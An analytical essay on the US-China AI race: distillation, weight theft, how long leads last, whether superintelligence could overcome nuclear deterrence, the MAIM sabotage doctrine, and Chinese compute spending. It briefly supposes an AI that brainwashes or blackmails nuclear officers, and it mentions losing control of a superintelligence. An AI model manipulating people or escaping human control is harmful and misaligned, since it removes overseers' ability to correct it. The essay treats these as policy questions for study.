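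OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspicious accounts in early 2026. They can also hide a model's reasoning and show only its conclusions, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with this. Neither measure can stop distillation completely while a company sells answers to the public. Refusing to sell access would, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for its next model. As a compromise, a company can sell its best model only to customers whose identity it has checked.

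### Researchers who move

Researchers learn some things at a laboratory that are never written down, such as which experiments failed or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. They take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and confidentiality agreements don't cover general skill. Abiri points out that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China, so there are many people who could take American methods back.

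Few AI researchers of Chinese origin have left American institutions. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes that of 100 who worked at one in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Prominent researchers who did move to Chinese companies include Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent. A few such people might be enough to bring the key ideas to China if Aschenbrenner was right that those ideas can be explained in a one-hour call.

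The United States could try to close this channel by refusing visas to Chinese researchers or keeping them out of its leading laboratories. According to Qian, people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so the United States would lose much more than China. Higher pay and plentiful computing power already keep most of these researchers in America.

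### Espionage and theft of weights

A spy could steal methods or a model's weights. Someone with the weights can run the model without the safeguards the developer puts around it, and can train it further.

A model's weights are easy to move. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes about six hours to send at one gigabit a second. A company can make theft over a network much harder by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, the same file would take a month to send. A speed limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the company also has to limit how many people can reach the weights and require more than one person to approve each copy.

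There is little public evidence of how often this happens. Abiri mentions a 2023 breach in which someone obtained details of OpenAI's internal work, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model that March, after which developers around the world built their own versions. He also mentions stolen ChatGPT passwords, but those give access to a customer's account, not to the model. None of these cases shows that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Such a theft could still have happened without becoming public, since the thief would want to keep it quiet and the victim might never notice.

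As long as a follower can distil a public model or download an open one, stealing weights gains it only a few months. Theft would probably become more attractive as those channels closed. If the leader kept a much better model for itself, theft might be the only quick way to get it.

### The durable lead assumption

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the short lags to attack the argument that a country should put off safety rules until its lead in AI is secure. That argument makes sense only if a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting gap, which he calls the durable lead assumption. He considers three things that might make a lead last: the enormous cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the trouble customers have switching to another supplier's AI.

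He argues that none of them had stopped Chinese models from catching up, although American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024 and China's was $9.3 billion. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, and the gap on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. He concludes that a lead in AI will probably last months and that countries are accepting permanent risks in return for it.

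Scores like these exaggerate the convergence. Both countries' models were approaching the top of the scale, so the scores can't show which would do better on harder tests. On Epoch's index, which includes harder tests, the gap never closed. Abiri's argument still works almost as well with Epoch's figures as with Stanford's, because a steady lag of seven months is still short.

There are better reasons to think the gap could grow. Chinese companies have been renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu reportedly had to delay new models as Washington tightened its rules on this in 2026. With fewer chips, Chinese companies would run fewer copies of their models, so a Chinese model with the same test scores as an American one could still do less work in total. American companies are also becoming more secretive about how their models reason.

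Published tests also miss models that a company has not released. Some Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If the estimate that China will match it 11 months after the announcement is right, the lag measured from internal use is more than a year. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because American companies were holding back their strongest models. Epoch also lists unreleased models as a reason its figures may understate the gap. A company that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research could get further ahead without outsiders seeing any change in the lag.

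Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules for a year of superiority might be rational if that year allowed a country to do something decisive. A short lag is evidence against a lasting lead in models, but it does not show what the leader could do before the rival caught up.

### What a past lag can show

All the lags measured so far come from a period when American companies sold access to most of their best models soon after finishing them. Chinese companies could buy or rent advanced chips, though not always the best ones and not always legally, and the frontier advanced at a fairly steady rate. Chinese models took between four and 14 months to match the leading American models on a general index. If these conditions continue, there is good reason to expect the next lag to last months rather than years.

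The past lag would be a poor guide to the future if a government cut off rented chips or a company kept a powerful model to itself. Either could lengthen the lag, while a single theft could reduce it to a few weeks. If American defences against distillation hold, Chinese models should fall further behind, which would provide better evidence about distillation's effect. But the defences and the tighter rules on renting chips arrived at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any change.

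Faster progress would also make the same lead in months a larger lead in capability. At the 2026 rate of progress, a seven-month lead equaled about eight points on Epoch's index. If the frontier advanced four times as fast, it would equal about 33 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.

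## March 2025 onward: would a lead be militarily decisive, or be sabotaged first?

Most estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones. If the United States reached superintelligence with a lead that short, it would have only months to gain the upper hand over a nuclear-armed China, and could do so only if China did not intervene. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with the only superintelligence might build "superweapons" capable of overcoming nuclear deterrence, and that rivals such as China would therefore sabotage its project first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the congressional commission on AI, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

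The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would produce such weapons. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If he is right, there is much less reason to race or to sabotage whoever is winning.

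### What the leader would have to overcome

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons are revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has been unable to make it stop developing them.

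He compares the old kind of war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the result. A much larger economy or a much better army would therefore not be enough to conquer China. The leading country would have to destroy nearly all of China's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

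### Submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear powers put some of their weapons on submarines and mobile land launchers so that no enemy can destroy them all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could make the oceans "transparent", exposing the submarines, and could also track the launchers.

An attacker that has found the weapons must still destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned, in an attack that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying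 each one.

This assumes that each weapon's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. In reality, a breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine at once, or a mistaken assumption by the attacker might save them all. But the attacker would still have to know that its real chance was 99.95 per cent and not 99, and it is hard to see how even a superintelligence could know that without a realistic test. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining so much sensor data may be computationally impossible, however good the computer.

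The defender can also make the task harder by building decoys, keeping some bombers in the air, and hiding submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. These measures take time, and the defender has to realise that it needs them. But decoys are quicker to build than submarines, so a country surprised by its rival's progress would still have some options.

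### Missile defence

A superintelligence might instead design a shield that stops every incoming missile, as Ronald Reagan hoped to build in the 1980s. Fearon thinks this is even harder than a disarming attack. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and so can weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit. If the side launching them chooses their paths at random, even a superintelligence cannot predict them. Cheap decoys make the missiles even harder to stop.

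Nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile either. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could launch underwater drones from commercial ships near a port, or smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia, then used them to attack airfields there. Hiding nuclear bombs in foreign cities would be extremely dangerous, since someone might find one or set it off by accident, but a government that feared for its survival might do it anyway.

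A more plausible plan would combine the two approaches, with a first strike that destroyed most of the weapons and a shield that intercepted the rest. The shield could then be much less effective than one that had to stop a full attack. If five missiles survived and the shield had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The attacker would have a 41 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Few governments would accept that risk unless they thought the alternative was worse.

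### Cyberattacks on command systems

A cyberattack might achieve the same result without destroying anything, by stopping orders from reaching the weapons or by disabling the weapons. Fearon points out that cutting communications works only for a while, so the attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. Disabling the weapons could have a longer-lasting effect.

The obvious countermeasure is an air gap, which means keeping a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Nuclear forces already do this to a large extent. They can't do it completely, because a submarine at sea has to receive orders, but strong encryption and printed tables of random codes can protect those messages. In an emergency, crews could program missiles in advance to need no further contact after launch. That would protect the missiles from hackers but make mistakes harder to correct.

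An air gap does not protect the officers who control nuclear weapons from manipulation. Fearon imagines an AI that can brainwash or blackmail them, and admits he isn't sure what could be done. He adds that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems in such a world.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed that AI systems were already good at hacking by 2026. These systems threaten companies and public services, but are far from able to disarm a state. In the institute's tests, the model can reach the simulated networks, and a failed attempt has no consequences. An attacker trying to disarm China would have to break into isolated systems, disable them all at once, keep them disabled, and confirm that this had worked before acting on it. Open-weight models have been only months behind the leading models at hacking, so a rival could soon use similar tools to find and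 repair its own weaknesses.

### Weapons nobody has invented

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any particular superweapon than about the leader's ability to develop and field new ones faster than anyone else, so a list of countermeasures to familiar weapons may not address their concern. Aschenbrenner, too, expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence.

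Fearon calls this kind of argument "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it, and nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He suggests some limits on what a superintelligence could do. It can't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It can't forecast a one-off event that depends on millions of hidden details. It may have a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people still have to build factories, agree on thousands of small decisions and train an army to use the drones.

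In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers a speculative attack in which tiny drones might temporarily block an enemy's missile launchers by setting off small explosions. He thinks the attack would probably miss some launchers, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

Neither side can prove its case about inventions that do not exist. But because factories take time to build, nuclear deterrence is in more danger if the lead lasts for years or if the decisive weapon needs hardly any manufacturing. Cyberattack is the best example of a weapon that needs so little manufacturing, which is a good reason to isolate command systems better now.

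Even if nuclear deterrence survives, a lead in AI could help a country win battles. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Losing such a war would be a disaster for the United States and its allies, but it would not give China permanent control of the world.

### Deterrence by sabotage

However, leaders may believe that a disarming strike is possible when it isn't, and act on that belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, argues that stability depends more on decision-makers' expectations about AI than on what the technology can do. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence and gives *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example.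 Such hype could itself be dangerous if generals take it seriously.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this fear into a system of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Each country would threaten to wreck any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and would hold back from its own attempt because it expected rivals to wreck it. The threats form an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage and moves on to open cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues reserve physical attacks for a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds corrupting a rival's models and destroying its chip supply chain to the ladder.

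Suppose American laboratories handed over all their research to AI systems, which then began designing their own successors. China might first secretly interfere with a few training runs. If the work continued, China might openly shut down a data centre with a cyberattack and warn that missiles could follow. The hope is that the United States would foresee this and never start, or would agree to limits that also applied to China.

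Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. Under MAD, a country retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it sabotages a rival's AI project before the project is finished, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. MAIM can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It also has the more modest goal of preventing a reckless race for some years, until governments can agree on limits and verify them.

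It does require that each side can see roughly what the other is doing and has some means of stopping it. Both must also remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments against protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.

Past sabotage of nuclear programmes does not show that a country can safely bomb the data centres of a nuclear great power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as precedents Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea built its weapons anyway.

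### Objections and replies

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on frontier AI, backed by a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a policy works only if other countries can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to redesign the next model. A sudden improvement in algorithms might leave no visible trace.

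Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. They also say that, in most projections, a self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, not days. That would leave time to act, provided spies noticed the beginning.

Peter Wildeford objects that AI progress has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*). Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line. They add that vague threats can still deter, since nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft and NATO airspace, but he also describes how the leader could advance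 in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because AI already does part of AI research and its share can rise gradually.

The leader might also spread its computing over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that moving them would take the leader time and money. This seems right for now, but the situation could become worse if dispersed training improves or AI makes networks much harder to penetrate. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, since milder forms of sabotage would no longer work. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to succeed should build data centres in remote places and leave them somewhat open to cyberattack, while someone who wants to win the race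 should do the opposite.

RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues also object that an attack based on poor intelligence could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence creates this danger by itself, and that a recognised escalation ladder gives both sides chances to stop. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. That argument may be legally persuasive, but the victim of the sabotage might still retaliate.

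The other objection is that a country loses its project whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well keep going. One reply is that resisting sabotage is expensive, and that milder attacks could steer the leader towards safer methods even if it refused to stop. A better reply is that a country that gave in would have to stop only its most dangerous research, and could keep using its data centres for ordinary business, whereas an attack might destroy them. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful when the demand is narrow.

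Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but the six-month threshold matters because Chinese models are about seven months behind. A six-month delay to only American development would wipe out most of the lead, so a rival could stop the leader from exploiting superintelligence without preventing its development.

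### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had argued a few months earlier, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that the assumptions behind the usual case for a race also give a reason to avoid one. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, including a way around nuclear weapons, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

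They consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- China might think that it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

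Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because China will keep up if it can steal American research and will have more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could also overpower democracy at home.

They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are as follows.

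| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

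The result depends on the large difference between 10 and 2. In another example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally disastrous, the United States should build. Holding back would make sense only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also brought a 15 per cent chance of a disastrous war (an invented figure), the total risk of racing would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.9), or 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be slightly better. So the argument works only if there is a fairly high probability that China would attack.

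There is some evidence that a state that is behind might attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. However, players do not risk their own cities, and deciding to attack requires more confidence than deciding to race. An American government might race because it saw a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence would be decisive, and treat the cost as insurance, but a Chinese government would want to be much surer before bombing a country that could still destroy it.

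China could also make its nuclear forces harder to destroy, as Fearon suggests, and keep developing its own AI. Mueller thinks it might even be content for the United States to reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and make better use of it. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. China might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

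The *Manhattan Trap* argument is therefore strongest when China cannot catch up. Strict export controls, better protection against theft and a refusal to share models would help an American lead last, but they would also leave China with fewer alternatives to using force. This does not make those policies wrong, but a government that wants a lasting lead should expect the risk of attack to grow as it succeeds.

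Much also depends on whether an agreement is possible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look the same and checking them would expose too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman use Vaynman and Volpe's earlier theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They accept that governments can't control AI in general, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because of its unusually large data centres. They acknowledge that it would stand out less if developers learned to train such systems on smaller clusters or across many sites. A shorter version of their case, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine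 America’s National Security* (2025), urges President Trump to force China to negotiate by opposing any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

In her chapter of the same volume, Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period quickly, with enough openness for each side to follow the other's progress, might therefore be safer than a long and secretive race.

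She also expects AGI to help. Leaders could use it to simulate how a rival might react to a blockade, or what sanctions would do to their own economy. If both countries used broadly similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other. Under her proposal, governments and companies would keep their own models but agree on some common ways of testing them.

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union took many years to develop the ideas and habits that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, whereas AI might change the balance of power within weeks or months. Companies already shorten safety tests to keep up with competitors. Armies under the same pressure might give automated systems so much freedom that a war could start and spread before any leader understood what was happening.

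Kreps's argument assumes moderate openness, including published test results and visible computing power. She recognises that a country which reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't. A government that believed in a decisive advantage would have an especially strong reason to hide how close it was. Shared simulations have a similar problem, since neither country is likely to back down because of a forecast its rival helped to produce. Her more practical suggestions, such as tracking chips and electricity use, would reduce uncertainty at any speed. Openness would do more than speed to steady relations, and a faster race would leave less time to agree on it.

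## 2020 to 2026: what China is spending and what it buys

How long an American lead lasts depends partly on how much computing power China can build. China's government, state companies and private firms have announced enormous investments in it, so money is probably not the main problem. Chinese factories can't yet make enough good AI chips, and they are especially short of the memory those chips need.

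### What the government has announced

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that China planned to put about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) into a national network of data centres over five years. According to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was drafting the plan. Under the plan, state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and at least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Most of the money would come from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds. The plan was at an early stage and could still change, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить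 Nvidia*.

The NDRC has since announced a larger figure without confirming the plan. On 31 July its spokesperson said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan excluded private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so it could be the state-backed half of the official figure, though this is only a guess. The announcement did not mention the bonds or an 80 per cent rule.

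The rule is plausible, though. Prior (2026), in *China Plans $300 Billion Data Center Blitz To Challenge U.S. Dominance*, writes that Beijing told data centres in August 2025 to buy at least half their chips from Chinese suppliers, and by November had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects. Projects less than 30 per cent complete reportedly had to remove any foreign chips already installed. The industry ministry's telecoms plan for 2026 to 2030 also promotes Chinese chips, but City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push* describes this as better adaptation to them, which is much weaker than a quota.

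Some much larger figures cover far more than AI. The computing network is one of the "Six Networks", a programme that also covers water, electricity, telecommunications, logistics and underground pipes. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* cites a broker's estimate of more than 26 trillion yuan for all six, including flood defences and gas mains. The power grid alone should receive over 5 trillion yuan by 2030, according to NDRC figures in 24 Chasa's *„Шестте мрежи“ осигуряват солидна опора за висококачествено икономическо развитие*. Data centres will use only part of its electricity.

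The computing network builds on the 2022 programme East Data, West Compute, which moves data processing from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap land and electricity. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes the same layout of eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. The National Data Administration said in 2024 that direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, which is small compared with the later plans.

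### Funds, companies and investors

China's third national chip fund, usually called Big Fund III, invests in chipmakers and the firms that supply them with machines and materials. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* puts it at $47.5 billion. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports a second state fund, worth $8.2 billion, for AI start-ups. Both figures are total capital, which the funds' managers may take years to invest.

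China's large internet companies spend more. In February 2025, Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan for 2026, about half of it for AI chips. Tencent reported capital expenditure of 76.8 billion yuan for 2024. According to Xinhua, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

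| Kind of money | What it is for | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State plan | Computing networks (NDRC), mainly company money | 4 trillion yuan ($589bn) | 2026–2030 | Planned |
| State plan | Data-centre network (Bloomberg) | 2 trillion yuan ($295bn) | Five years | Reported, unconfirmed |
| State plan | Power grid (NDRC) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($740bn) | 2026–2030 | Planned |
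| State plan | East Data, West Compute hubs | 43.5bn yuan ($6bn) | 2022 to mid-2024 | Spent |
| State fund | Big Fund III | $47.5bn | From 2024 | Planned |
| State fund | AI start-up fund | $8.2bn | From 2025 | Planned |
| Company capex | Alibaba | 380bn yuan ($53bn) | Three years from 2025 | Planned |
| Company capex | ByteDance | 160bn yuan ($23bn) | 2026 | Reported |
| Company capex | Tencent | 76.8bn yuan ($11bn) | 2024 | Spent |
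| Company capex | Private computing companies in Inner Mongolia | Over 200bn yuan ($29bn) | To mid-2026 | Reported |
| Venture and other private investment | Chinese AI companies | $12.4bn | 2025 | Spent |

Adding these figures would count some money twice, because Alibaba's data centres presumably count towards the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan and may also appear in the Inner Mongolia figure.

Much of this money has little to do with superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a practical tool (Chan (2026)). The State Council wants AI applications, agents and devices to spread to 70 per cent of the economy by 2027, though Rhodium finds such targets vague. Some Chinese companies do aim for AGI, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose founder told employees in July that the company was still committed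 to it.

### American spending and a misleading ratio

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026. The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan, the expected spending on all of China's computing networks, averages $118 billion a year. The four companies' total is about six times that, and about 12 times the annual average of $59 billion in the plan Bloomberg reported. These ratios somewhat overstate the gap because the American figure includes things like Amazon's warehouses, and labour and construction cost less in China.

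OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a separate American project, in January 2025. They said they would start with $100 billion and invest up to $500 billion over four years. Like the Chinese totals, these figures were intentions. American plans also slip, and Prior cites a Bloomberg report from April that nearly half of the US data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

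Stanford's AI Index gives a far more lopsided comparison, with private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. This is not the ratio of total AI spending, because the index counts money that investors put into private AI companies, and most Chinese AI spending takes other forms. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for data centres largely from their own revenue, while state funds and state-owned telecoms companies pay for others. Alibaba's plan alone averages about $18 billion a year, more than the index's whole figure for China. The American figure also leaves out nearly all of the four big companies' capital expenditure, which was about $410 billion in 2025.

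Data-centre spending is a better guide. Rhodium estimates that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The gap in installed computing power was smaller. Rhodium cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. Chips stay in use for years, so the installed total also reflects earlier spending. The surge in American spending in 2025 and 2026 should widen the gap in computing power if the data centres open.

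### Turning 2 trillion yuan into computing power

The plan Bloomberg described can give a rough idea of what such sums buy. The calculation depends on the price and speed of a Chinese AI chip, and both are uncertain.

Huawei's new Ascend 950PR chip probably costs less than $16,000. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*), and hopes to make about 750,000 950PRs this year, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. That would be $16,000 per chip if the 950PR brought in all the revenue, but Huawei sells older AI chips too.

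Observatory Agent Phenomenology reports Huawei's claim that a card with this chip performs 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. If the card does 16-bit operations a quarter as fast, as is common, it performs 0.39 quadrillion of them a second, or about 39 per cent as many as an Nvidia H100. An exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations a second.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
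| Convert 2 trillion yuan to dollars | 6.79 yuan to the dollar | $295 billion |
| Set aside the money for AI chips | Half; the rest pays for buildings, networks and power equipment | $147 billion |
| Take the Chinese suppliers' share | 80 per cent | $118 billion |
| Divide by the price of a chip | $16,000 | 7.4 million chips |
| Add up their theoretical speed | 0.39 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second each | 2,900 exaflops |
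| Compare with Nvidia's H100 | 0.99 quadrillion each | 2.9 million H100s |
| Allow for time lost waiting for data | 40 per cent of theoretical speed | 1,150 exaflops |

The Chinese government's figures imply a similar cost. Xinhua put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, and the industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800. If the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan paid for the increase between the two, each exaflop would cost about 525 million yuan. The worked example gives about 555 million, counting the matching share of the buildings and other equipment. The two estimates may be close partly by luck, because some of the 4 trillion went into capacity that was already running in June. Xinhua doesn't specify how many bits each operation uses. China had the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s in June if the figure is for 16-bit operations,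 and half that if it is for 8-bit operations.

To reach its target, China needs to expand capacity by about 40 per cent a year, far less than it managed in the year to June. Either the ministry was being cautious or it did not expect to repeat that year's growth.

American output is much larger. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. The B300 is one of Nvidia's leading chips, which Feith writes are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the 7.4 million Huawei chips are equivalent to between 0.9 million and 1.5 million B300s, so five years of Chinese spending would buy as much computing power as American companies produce in seven to eleven weeks of 2026.

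This comparison is somewhat unfair to China because it treats every chip bought over five years as a 2026 model. Huawei's chips will improve, and better ones would give more computing power for the same money. At a lower price of $8,000 each, the money would buy nearly 15 million chips instead of 7.4 million, but Huawei would have to make the extra chips. Even 7.4 million is almost ten times its target for 2026, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent want chips as well.

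### SMIC's factories

SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI chips, and export controls have kept it at 7 nanometres. TSMC is already moving to 2 nanometres. According to Rhodium, TSMC's capacity for processes more advanced than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what SMIC and Huawei have at 7 nanometres.

Outside estimates of how many wafers SMIC produces differ widely. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative figure of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 for processes of 7 nanometres and below, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a plan to increase output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 a month by 2030. That implies a starting point of 20,000. The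 two estimates may cover different factories, especially since Huawei is building its own.

The number of working chips a factory makes also depends on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. If a wafer holds 80 large AI chips, a 20 per cent yield gives 16 good ones and a 50 per cent yield gives 40. That improvement adds as many working chips as building one and a half more factories at the lower yield. SMIC's yields are well below TSMC's. American Affairs reports that SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing Dutch lithography machines beyond their intended limits, often with low and inconsistent yields.

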